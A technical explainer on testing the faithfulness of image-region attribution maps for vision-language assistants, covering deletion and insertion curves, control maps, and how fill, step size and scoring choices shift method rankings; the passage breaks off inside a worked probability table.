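# Testing whether image-region explanations of vision-language assistants are faithful

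## What a region map claims and what would show it to be wrong

A vision-language assistant (also called an LVLM, MLLM or VLM) is a language model that takes an image and text and generates a text answer. Users, such as a radiologist reading its report on an X-ray, often want to know which part of the image the answer came from. An attribution map is meant to show this by scoring every region of the image for how much it contributed to that answer. Software usually draws the scores as a coloured overlay.

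Researchers built most region-map methods for image classifiers and later adapted them to vision-language assistants. The maps are easy to produce and often look sensible, but that is not evidence that they are right about the model. Most attempts to check them use open-weight models of roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters, because most methods need the model's raw output scores, gradients or attention weights, which commercial services rarely expose. One exception, *AnswerMap* (2026), needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and its developers also ran it on a commercial model, GPT-6-sol.

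### From pixels to an answer

A user might give LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant that many of these studies use, a photograph of a kitchen and ask, "Is there a cup on the table?" The image enters at 336 × 336 pixels. A vision encoder, a network trained beforehand to turn pictures into vectors, divides it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and returns one vector for each, 576 in all, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). A small network called the projector then maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words, producing visual tokens. The projector was a single matrix in the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The language model, or decoder, processes the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. In this example, "Yes" has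 the highest probability, and the model then adds a full stop and ends its answer.

A score for a visual token therefore becomes a score for a square of the image, but the correspondence is loose. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the token at the cup's position may also contain information about the table. Newer designs loosen the correspondence further. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. The model also takes further visual tokens from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them at the first three layers of the decoder.

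A map based only on the input tokens can miss image information that enters the model at deeper layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the recoloured version to either the input or the deeper layers, but not both. In DeepStack, the model that introduced the extra tokens, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the deeper layers received the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only at the input changed 65–74% of answers, and recolouring only at the deeper layers changed none. A map that covers only the input tokens would therefore be reasonable for Qwen3-VL on these questions but would miss most of the image's effect on DeepStack's answers. Methods that alter the pixels avoid this problem because a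 change to the image reaches every route.

### The target score

A map has to explain some number. The usual choice, the target score, is the log-probability of the answer *y* that the model gave. The model generates an answer token by token, so this is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

Suppose the answer is "Yes" followed by a full stop, with these invented probabilities:

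| Image | p("Yes") | p(".") after "Yes" | Product | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | −0.157 |
| Cup hidden | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | −1.255 |
| Piece of wall hidden | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 | −0.179 |

Hiding the cup causes a loss of 1.10 and hiding the wall causes a loss of 0.02, so a good map should rank the cup far above the wall. All of the loss comes from "Yes" and none from the full stop, which depends on grammar rather than the picture.

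All three rows score the same answer. With the cup hidden the model would say "No", but the table still gives the probability of "Yes." *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for scoring the original answer instead of generating a new one: it isolates the effect on the prediction the model actually made, it avoids the noise of random sampling, and it takes a single pass through the network per altered image. Scoring the original answer also reveals large changes that a new answer can hide. If hiding the cup's handle lowers p("Yes") from 0.90 to 0.55, the model still says "Yes", and only the fixed-answer score shows the drop. The same convention applies to longer outputs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs parts of the image while keeping a whole chain of generated reasoning fixed, and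 *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) fixes the words before the one under test.

Long answers dilute the score because some of their words are easy to predict from the question alone, such as "cup" after "Yes, there is a". In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) therefore compare each token's log-probability on the real image with its log-probability on a fully blurred one, and sum only over tokens where the difference exceeds a threshold. They always leave out the first token, which often just sets the structure of the sentence. This rule is sensible for a paragraph, but if applied literally to the answer "Yes.", it would discard the only token that matters. Other studies use the margin between two candidate answers or count how often the answer changes, so it is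 worth checking which number a given map explains.

### How the maps come about

Several methods start from attention, the set of weights that determines how much content each position in a decoder layer takes in from earlier positions. A raw attention map shows the weights from the answer, or from the last token of the prompt, to the visual tokens, often averaged over layers. A known problem is the attention sink, a token that receives high attention whatever the question or content. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how content travels from input to output. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of the target score, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in that weight. Transformer-MM (T-MM) is the version that appears most often.

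Grad-CAM, developed for image classifiers, weights the feature maps of one chosen layer by their gradients and adds them up. LLaVA-CAM adapts it to assistants. Integrated gradients accumulates gradients in small steps from an empty reference image to the real one, so its scores add up to the difference in target score between the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the target score itself backwards through the network under rules that conserve the total at each layer, and AttnLRP extends these rules to attention.

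Other methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion hides one region at a time and records the drop in the target score. RISE hides many random combinations of regions and gives each region the average score over the images in which it stayed visible. *AnswerMap* reports that this takes 4,000 to 8,000 passes per map. Mask optimization searches directly for a mask whose marked pixels lower the score when removed and raise it when restored. Xing and colleagues extended one such method, iGOS++, to free-form answers.

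*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) presents TAM, which makes a separate map for each generated token from the activations of the visual tokens and subtracts an estimate of the interference from other tokens. Finally, one can ask the model to name the box that contains its evidence, but that box is another generated answer and may have little to do with how the model produced the first one.

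These methods do not all measure the same thing. If there are two cups on the table, hiding either one changes little because the other still supports "Yes", so occlusion gives both a low score. Showing the model each cup on its own, as *AnswerMap* does with strips of the image, gives both a high score. Neither result is a mistake, because occlusion measures whether a region is necessary given the rest of the image, while the strips measure whether it is sufficient alone. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices of this sort, such as the reference image or the rule for propagating scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that most attribution scores, including all gradient-based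 ones, measure the effect of an intervention only under assumptions that papers rarely state.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. For a region map, this is the difference between matching what the model used and matching what a person expects it to have used.

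Suppose the map in the kitchen example marks only the cup, but when the photograph is replaced with a plain grey rectangle, the model still answers "Yes", with a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.90. The model has a language prior, a tendency to give an answer from the text alone, perhaps because most questions of the form "Is there a cup on the table?" in its training data came with a picture of a cup. The map matches what a careful person would have drawn, but it is wrong about the model, whose answer barely depends on the cup. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA-RAD, an assistant for chest X-rays, which agrees with its own text-only answers 99.1% of the time.

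A faithful map can also look wrong. If the model says "Yes" because it detected a saucer, a faithful map marks the saucer, and an observer concludes that the map is broken. *GLIMPSE* (2025) points out that scoring maps by their agreement with human attention penalizes a method for finding valid cues that people did not use, and for correctly marking the regions that led a model to hallucinate.

The most careful measurement of plausibility comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*. Sixty annotators answered questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" and marked the three patches, on a 12 × 12 grid, that mattered most to them. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top patch from the paper's proposed method was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest patch the annotators chose, compared with 3.6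 for an earlier tool, LVLM-Interpret. Zhu and colleagues also describe the earlier tool's maps as noisy, partly because for "Is there a glass?" the marked area misses the main part of the glass. These results are good evidence of what people will accept, but they cannot show which map is more faithful, because a model that relies on scattered cues would have a scattered faithful map. The paper tests faithfulness separately. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because if people could tell by looking what the model had used, they would not need the explanation.

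### Four ways to catch a map out

What remains is to treat the map as a claim about the model and try to break it. Four tests do this.

- Deletion and insertion curves track the target score while the tester removes regions in the map's order, or restores them to an emptied image. If the score barely moves when the top-ranked regions go, the ranking is in trouble. A steep fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because holes in an image can upset a model regardless of what they covered.
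- Parameter randomization replaces trained weights with random ones. A map that stays the same cannot be describing what the model learned. A map that changes may still be wrong both times.
- Known-evidence images are pictures that someone has built, edited or filtered so that the deciding region is known. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, kept only X-rays on which editing the annotated region flipped the model's answer and editing the rest did not. A map that misses the region has failed on that image, while a hit might only show that the method favours conspicuous objects.
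- Direct comparison sets the map against a causal map, made by hiding each region in turn and recording the change in the target score. Sadanandan and Behzadan hide 256 patches one by one. Disagreement counts against the map, but agreement is only as good as the causal map, which depends on what fills the hole and which misses evidence that appears twice.

Each test can show that a map is unfaithful but cannot prove that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that a single clear counterexample disproves faithfulness, whereas proving it would require checking a very large set of inputs. They also think that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and that the useful question is how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

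A deletion test that seems to refute a map can be hard to interpret. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) ask a model "Is there a tennis racket?" and use a human-drawn box around the racket as the map. Deleting the boxed region hardly lowers the model's confidence, because the text is enough to support the answer. They conclude that the test gives a poor score to a perfect explanation. The test could equally be right, and the box could be plausible but mark something the model did not need for this answer. Which reading is better depends on whether the model used the racket as redundant evidence or did not use it at all, and the deletion curve alone cannot distinguish these cases.

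### Why a score needs a control

The result of any of these tests can be interpreted only by comparison with a control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masks the regions that a model's attention ranks highest, and accuracy on a visual search benchmark falls by 47.3 percentage points. Covering any part of the image could cause some of that drop. Masking the same number of random regions lowers accuracy by 6.1 points, so most of the drop is due to which regions were masked.

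The random regions serve as a control map, which is a map that does not depend on the model. Other controls are a blob in the centre of the image, the output of an edge detector, or the whole image marked as important. Each can still score well, for example because photographers put their subjects in the middle or because objects have edges.

Comparing a map with a random control can reverse the conclusion about whether it is faithful. In the deletion test of *AnswerMap*, greying out the eight cells (of 64) that the best attention layer ranked highest changed 18.8% of correct answers on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, while greying out random cells changed 8.2%. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, the figures were 3.0% and 4.5%, so the attention map did worse than chance. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how well attention in the medical model MedGemma covered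 the boxes that radiologists had drawn. The score of 0.037 is hard to interpret alone, but it was lower than the scores for shifted boxes (0.042) and for random boxes placed far away (0.052).

The whole-image control reveals a different weakness. Among the eleven existing methods that Xiong and colleagues compared, gradient-weighted attention had the best overlap with the verified regions on one X-ray dataset, at 39.2%. It recovered 99.9% of the area of those regions at a precision of 39.3%, but a box around nearly the entire X-ray would produce similar figures.

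A test also needs some map that passes, because if every map fails, the test itself may be broken. To check this, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two conventional X-ray classifiers, and both classifiers' maps clearly beat shuffled maps at locating the annotated findings. The margin was much smaller on the insertion curve, which they tested for one classifier. The area under the curve was 0.690 for the real map and 0.666 for a random one.

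## Deletion and insertion curves for a generated answer

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion curves for image classifiers in 2018, in the paper that introduced RISE, a random-masking method. Samek and colleagues had earlier proposed pixel flipping, which removes pixels or small patches in the order the explanation map ranks them and tracks how the classifier's score falls. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early as pixels are removed and recover early as they are restored.

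For assistants, testers replace the class probability with the fixed-answer target score.

### The procedure

1. The model answers the question about the intact image, and the tester keeps that answer, token for token, for every later step.
2. The tester covers the whole image with the fill, and records the target score of the fixed answer on both the intact and the emptied image.
3. The tester sorts the regions (pixels, patches or larger segments) by their scores in the map, highest first. Only the order matters from here on, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 produce the same curves as scores of 3, 2 and 1.
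4. For the deletion curve, the tester covers the top region, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from the emptied image and uncovers regions in the same order.
5. After each step, the tester rescores the fixed answer on the altered image.
6. The tester rescales the scores so that the intact image has 1 and the emptied image has 0.
7. The area under the rescaled curve is the result. A low area is good for deletion and a high area is good for insertion.

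Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the altered images of step 4 as follows, where *I* is the intact image, *B* the emptied one, and *M*ₖ a mask that equals 1 on the *k* highest-ranked regions and 0 elsewhere:

$$I^{(k)}_{\text{del}} = I \odot (1 - M_k) + B \odot M_k, \qquad I^{(k)}_{\text{ins}} = I \odot M_k + B \odot (1 - M_k)$$

If *s* is the target score, step 6 replaces it with

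$$\tilde{s}(X) = \frac{s(X) - s(B)}{s(I) - s(B)}$$

In the kitchen example, the intact photograph scored −0.157 and the photograph with the cup hidden scored −1.255. If the emptied image scores −1.60, the rescaled score with the cup hidden is (−1.255 + 1.60) / (−0.157 + 1.60) = 0.24, so hiding the cup alone removes about three quarters of the image's contribution to the answer. Rescaled scores fall below 0 when an altered image scores lower than the emptied one. They become unstable when the intact and emptied images score almost the same, as happens when the model can predict the answer from the text alone.

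### Four regions worked through

Suppose an image has four regions of equal size. One map ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, D, B, A. Removing regions in each order gives these rescaled scores:

| Regions removed | First map (A, B, C, D) | Second map (C, D, B, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the trapezoid rule gives the first map a deletion area of

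$$0.25 \times \left( \tfrac{1.0}{2} + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2} \right) = 0.275$$

and the second map 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.7875. The first map wins clearly because it puts A first, and A carries most of the evidence. (Schinagl and colleagues average the scores after each step instead of using trapezoids. That would give the first map 0.15, but the difference vanishes when there are thousands of small steps.)

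These runs also give most of the points on the insertion curves. After the second map's run has removed C, D and B, only A is visible and the score is 0.8, which is also the first point of the first map's insertion curve. With A and B visible, the score is 0.9. The next point needs A, B and C visible together, and neither run includes that image. If restoring a region never lowers the score, the missing value lies between 0.9 and 1.0, and the first map's insertion area lies between 0.775 and 0.80. The second map's curve is missing the score with C alone, and by the same reasoning its insertion area lies between 0.25 and 0.30. The assumption is only a simplification, and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that a token's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears.

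If both curves use the same fill, the insertion area of a ranking equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking. The two deletion runs therefore also give exact insertion curves for two other rankings. Reversing the first run restores D, C, B and A in turn, with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 and an area of 0.275. Reversing the second restores A, B, D and C, with an area of 0.7875.

Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so random maps have equal insertion and deletion areas on average. Some papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area as a single score, which averages zero for random maps. In the example, the first map scores about 0.5 and the second about −0.5. A clearly negative score means that the map's order is worse than a random one, and readers can check this even if the paper ran no random control.

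### What the curves have found

A full curve covers the whole image, but some papers concentrate on the first part, where the top-ranked regions matter most. *GLIMPSE* computes the area over the first 5, 15 or 30% of the image and divides it by the width of that span. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the rescaled score at the same three points. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* reports the change in log-probability at 10, 20 and 30%. With one region covered, the first map in the example would get 0.65 as a partial area, 0.3 as a point on the curve and 0.7 as a drop, and the second map would get 0.975, 0.95 and 0.05. All three measures favor the first map here, but the numbers are not comparable across papers.

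*GLIMPSE* proposes a form of gradient-weighted attention that gives deeper layers more weight and merges the maps of all the answer's tokens. The paper tests it on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with open-ended questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset that records which parts of each image people attended to. Insertion started from a blurred image. Over the first 30% of patches, the new method had a deletion area of 0.617 and an insertion area of 0.424. The best variant of T-MM, restricted to the last twelve layers, had 0.719 and 0.321, and raw attention had 0.723 and 0.249. Restoring the top 5% of patches as ranked by attention rollout gave an insertion area of −0.089, which means the model was on average less confident than with the blurred image.

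Maps of human attention, averaged over at least three people per question, scored better than all of these methods at every budget on both curves. At 30% they scored 0.589 on deletion and 0.502 on insertion. *GLIMPSE* treats them as an approximate gold standard, but they are also controls, because people made them without access to the model. A map can therefore get the best score in the table with no information about this particular model, as long as it marks where the answer is visible. The model does seem to lose confidence when the relevant parts of the image are removed, which is reassuring. But a good score alone cannot show that a method has used any information from the model's internals.

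Gong and colleagues needed a map that took little enough computation to produce repeatedly during training. Their method sums each visual token's direct contribution to the answer's output score through the attention heads and ignores indirect routes through other tokens. They concede that gradient or perturbation methods might be more faithful. They tested their method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each dataset, using a blank canvas. On captions for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, deleting the top 5, 15 and 30% of pixels left 71.0, 59.5 and 50.3% of the normalized score. AttnLRP, the next-best method, left 76.4, 64.2 and 52.9%.

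The insertion results were more mixed. With 15% of the pixels restored, TAM recovered 23.5% of the score, compared with 14.4% for the new map, and at 30% AttnLRP was slightly ahead. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, all seven methods had negative scores after 5% of the pixels were restored, from −2.7% to −11.8%. The caption scored lower with a few fragments on a blank canvas than with the blank canvas alone, so at 5% the test probably measures the effect of an unusual image as much as the quality of the ranking.

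*Evidence Recomposition* tests single object words from COCO captions rather than whole captions, which mix words with different evidence. Its maps start from the logit lens, which applies the language model's output matrix to each visual token's hidden state to measure how strongly that state favours the target word. The method averages these maps over three rescaled versions of the image, then subtracts a pattern estimated from the preceding words. On Qwen2-VL-2B, deleting the top 10% of pixels lowered the word's log-probability by an average of 1.205, against 0.942 for TAM. These drops correspond to multiplying the probability by 0.30 and 0.39. The new method also led at 20% and 30%, on both curves and on all four models tested.

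The paper argues for small budgets because large masks produce images unlike any natural one, and because the score eventually stops changing as the mask grows. It supports this with a first-order approximation of how the score responds to small changes in the image. The practical argument is sound, but the approximation supports it only loosely, since replacing a tenth of the pixels outright is not a small change to those pixels.

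In the same results, deleting and restoring a region can have very different effects. On InternVL3-2B, restoring the top 10% of pixels to the emptied image raised the log-probability by 4.436, while deleting them from the intact image lowered it by only 1.260. The marked pixels are nearly enough to support the word, but the rest of the picture can support it too, which is a good reason to report both curves.

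Xing and colleagues ran complete curves for their adaptation of iGOS++, the mask-optimization method. They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian, an assistant with several vision encoders. They first discarded questions that any of these models could answer about as confidently from a fully blurred image. This left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench, three benchmarks designed to require vision. The results therefore apply only to questions on which the image clearly matters. These are their scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, where IIA is a relative of integrated gradients and the last column is simple subtraction:

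| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-MM | 0.869 | 0.283 | −0.586 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.689 | 0.372 | −0.317 |
| IIA | 0.333 | 0.870 | 0.537 |
| Adapted iGOS++ | 0.292 | 0.953 | 0.661 |

The adapted method also had the best scores on the other benchmarks and models. The two negative entries may be more informative. If both curves used the blurred image as fill, as the formulas in the paper suggest, T-MM ordered the pixels far worse than chance. Reversing its pixel order would give a deletion area of 0.283, slightly better than the adapted method's. Attention sinks in uninformative parts of the image are one possible cause. T-MM did not fail this way on every model, so a method's score on one assistant is poor evidence of its score on another. On LLaVA-OneVision, T-MM scored 0.045 on the same benchmark and IIA fell to −0.043, both close to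 what a random map would get.

The largest gains come from Chen and colleagues, whose method is called EAGLE. It divides the image into 64 segments that follow visible boundaries and builds a ranking by trial. At each step it tries every remaining segment and keeps the one that most increases the following quantity, where *S* is the set of segments chosen so far, *V* the set of all segments, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer:

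$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_t \bigl( 1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S) \bigr)$$

Here *p*(*y*ₜ | *S*) is the probability of the answer's token *y*ₜ when only *S* is visible, given the question and the earlier tokens. The first term is high when the chosen segments are enough to produce the answer, and the second is high when removing them makes the answer much less likely. In the four-region example, A alone would score 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.5, more than any other single region could, so EAGLE would rank it first. Ranking all 64 segments takes 2,080 evaluations.

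Chen and colleagues report average gains over existing methods of 20.0% in insertion and 13.4% in deletion on COCO captions, across LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5-4B. For questions from MMVP, they report gains of 20.6% and 8.1%. These MMVP gains are close to those on what they call sensitive tokens, whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. Over complete answers, the MMVP gains were smaller, between 2.6 and 9.0% for insertion and roughly 3 to 5% for deletion. They attribute this to the many words in such answers that depend on reasoning and language priors.

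### When a method optimizes its own test

EAGLE and iGOS++ both find their maps by altering the image and recording the target score, and the curves then judge them by altering the image and recording the target score. For EAGLE the overlap is almost complete. Let *S*ᵣ be the first *r* segments of a ranking of *N*. Adding up EAGLE's objective along the whole ranking, for an answer of one token, gives

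$$\sum_{r=1}^{N} F(S_r) = \sum_{r=1}^{N} p(y \mid S_r) + \sum_{r=1}^{N} \bigl( 1 - p(y \mid V \setminus S_r) \bigr) = N \, ( \text{Ins} - \text{Del} + 1 )$$

where Ins and Del are the unnormalized areas, computed as averages over the steps. If the test uses the same segments and the same fill, the best ranking by EAGLE's objective is by definition the ranking with the best insertion-minus-deletion score. The search is greedy and may miss that ranking, but its rivals were not looking for it at all.

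Xing and colleagues minimize a similar quantity:

$$\min_M \; f(\text{image with marked pixels blurred}) - f(\text{only marked pixels visible}) + g(M)$$

Here *f* is the target score and *g* penalizes masks that are large or ragged. The two main terms are a deletion score and an insertion score, so the method optimizes roughly what the evaluation measures. The overlap is looser than in EAGLE's case because the search adjusts one soft mask instead of following a whole ranking. Xing and colleagues conclude from the method's better scores that it is reliable enough for the rest of their study, but the overlap makes those scores weaker evidence of reliability.

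Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how large such an advantage can be. To show that both terms of EAGLE's objective are useful, they dropped each term in turn on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored the resulting maps on COCO captions. The last row gives iGOS++ for comparison.

| What the search rewards | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Removing only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
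| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 |

Each term alone achieves nearly the full score on its own curve but does much worse on the other. The search that rewards only restoring scores worse than iGOS++ on deletion, while the search that rewards only removing still beats iGOS++ on insertion, a curve it did not optimize. So some of the gain carries over to a different test on the same image, and some of it comes from optimizing the same curve used for scoring.

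Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network, AHA, directly to output maps with good deletion and insertion curves. They tested it on ImageNet classifiers, not on assistants. Sorting regions by score gives no useful gradient, because a small change in a region's score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two ranks abruptly. They therefore replace the hard order with a table of soft assignments, in which a region can be, say, 70% first and 30% second, and turn these into partly transparent masks. The training loss is the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve, estimated from 16 steps per image.

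On the 50,000 validation images, AHA reached a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611 for a standard vision transformer. Three further optimization steps on each test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649, although only the amount of optimization against the score had changed. Without the extra steps, AHA had a worse insertion-minus-deletion score (0.473) than TIS (0.496), which scores subsets of image tokens without optimizing the curves.

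To show that their results are not artefacts of the objective, Schinagl and colleagues report that AHA also does well on two other faithfulness scores, MAS and ROAD, and on a segmentation benchmark. This helps, although MAS and ROAD also work by altering the image, and the segmentation benchmark measures agreement with object outlines, which is closer to plausibility. They also acknowledge that the curves are proxies for explanation quality, and their main table suggests a risk in optimizing a proxy. MDA, an earlier method that optimizes the curves separately for each image, ranks behind only TIS and AHA on insertion-minus-deletion. But when each image was multiplied by its map, so that low-scored areas faded out, the classifier's confidence fell by 48.7% with MDA's maps, compared with less than 29% for every other method except Grad-CAM. AHA did reasonably well on this check, which doesn't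 test the ranking alone because it also depends on the size of a map's scores.

Optimizing the curves directly is defensible. They need no labels, and the search measures the same model it is explaining, so there is no test set to leak. If the user wants to know which few regions change the score most when covered or restored, it would be odd to prefer a method that doesn't search for them. In that case the curve measures what the user wants, and a better curve shows only that the search worked. But if the user wants to know what the model used on the intact image, the curve is a proxy, and a better curve needs support from a test that the search did not optimize.

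A win by EAGLE or iGOS++ shows that altering certain small regions changes the model's score, and it identifies those regions. A diffuse map that misses them has missed a real causal effect. The win does not show that the model relied on those regions when given the whole picture, because the search tests only altered pictures and may find alterations that disrupt the model for other reasons. Schinagl and colleagues expect this problem when training works on single pixels, because the network could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier. They therefore rank larger regions, vary the grid at random and penalize isolated peaks. EAGLE's segments and the smoothness penalty in iGOS++ probably offer some similar protection. A win also does not show whether a quite different set of regions would have scored equally well.

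Chen and colleagues report two further checks, but neither is a fully independent test of faithfulness. On captions by LLaVA-1.5, the highest point of EAGLE's map for an object word fell inside the object's box 80.5% of the time, against 66.2% for iGOS++ and 18.2% for TAM. The search did not use the boxes, so this result adds new information, but about the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. The second check starts from wrong yes-or-no answers about whether an object is present. Removing at most 10% of the regions corrected 77.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors when EAGLE chose the regions and 37.5% when iGOS++ did. EAGLE explained the correct answer instead of the one the model gave, and it chose regions by testing how hiding or showing them changed the correct answer's probability. That makes it useful for finding what misleads a model, but the check again measures what the search was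 optimizing.

The choice of objective can also affect what researchers conclude about the models. An earlier comparison of iGOS++ maps with human attention on VQA-HAT found a rank correlation of −0.20, which suggested that assistants attend to different image regions from people. *GLIMPSE* reports +0.25 and suggests that the negative value may come from an objective that rewards scattered pixels over coherent evidence. It used a different assistant and possibly different questions, so the two values can't show whether the objective caused the difference. But each method scored best on deletion and insertion in its own paper, and the two still support opposite conclusions about whether assistants attend to the same regions as people.

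## How fill, step size and score change the ranking

The deletion and insertion tests described so far differ in their settings. Gong and colleagues restored pixels to a blank canvas, Xing and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image, and *AnswerMap* greyed out the cells of a grid. Choices like these can change which of two maps ranks higher. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on image classifiers that are several years old, and researchers have repeated only some of them on assistants.

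### The fill

Covering a region removes its content, but it also produces a kind of image the model may never have seen in training. A black square over the cup in the kitchen photograph hides the cup and adds a dark object with sharp edges. If p("Yes") then falls, either change could be the cause, which is known here as the unfamiliar-input problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by including random masking in a deletion test alongside methods such as Grad-CAM. The paper attributes the fall in a classifier's score to both the lost information and the unnatural look of isolated altered pixels.

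Every fill has some weakness. A solid colour hides a region thoroughly but looks unnatural. Blur looks more natural but leaves the colours and rough shapes behind. Inpainting, which fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings, may redraw the object it was meant to hide, such as a cup. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from a classifier than any single colour did. The gap grew as the segments got smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform, and a one-pixel segment would not change at all.

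The fill also favours some kinds of map over others. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight methods on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their standard deletion test replaced pixels with the average colour of the dataset. They also ran ROAD, a deletion test from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours. Low scores are good on both, and the ranks are out of eight:

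| Method | Average-colour fill | Estimated fill (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.059 (1st) | 0.292 (7th) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 (4th) | 0.447 (8th) |
| RISE | 0.134 (6th) | 0.170 (2nd) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 (7th) | 0.201 (4th) |

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, tend to mark scattered pixels, while RISE and Grad-CAM mark smooth blobs. A likely reason for the reversal is that scattered grey dots disrupt a classifier badly, but a scattered dot can be restored almost perfectly from neighbouring pixels. Neither column is clearly right. The first may give a map a high score for finding pixels that disrupt the network when replaced, and the second may give a correct map a low score because its pixels were never really hidden.

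### Region size, number of steps and budget

Vandersmissen and Oramas then blurred the scattered maps and changed nothing else. SmoothGrad's insertion area rose from 0.387 to 0.565 and its ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, which would have moved it from last place to third. Integrated gradients also gained on insertion, but its deletion area worsened from 0.059 to 0.134, level with RISE. Removing a 9 × 9 neighbourhood around each top pixel, instead of the pixel alone, had a similar effect. Assistants such as LLaVA-1.5 process images in patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a test that removes whole patches may well rank two maps differently from one that removes single pixels.

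The number of steps matters because the test ignores the order of regions within a step. In the earlier four-region example, the map A, B, C, D had scores of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as its regions were removed. Suppose another map ranks the regions D, A, B, C and has scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. With four steps, the first map ranks higher because its area is smaller, at 0.275 compared with 0.40. If the tester removes two regions at a time, the scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 0 for the first map and 1.0, 0.1 and 0 for the second. The areas are then 0.35 and 0.30, so the second map ranks higher.

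The method that ranks first at a small budget can differ from the one that ranks first over the full curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran deletion with an inpainting fill on two classifiers. The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the most steeply at first, then flattened. The paper connects this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network fail, and notes that occlusion and LRP avoided them. A comparison that stopped early would have shown only the steep part. The 5% and 10% budgets in some assistant papers therefore call for caution, although a small budget keeps the altered image closer to a natural one.

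### Probability, log-probability or a changed answer

Probability and log-probability always agree on which of two altered images scores lower, but they can disagree about the area under a whole curve. Suppose an image has three regions, P, Q and R, and two maps rank them differently:

| Regions removed | p("Yes"), map P, Q, R | p("Yes"), map R, P, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
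| 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

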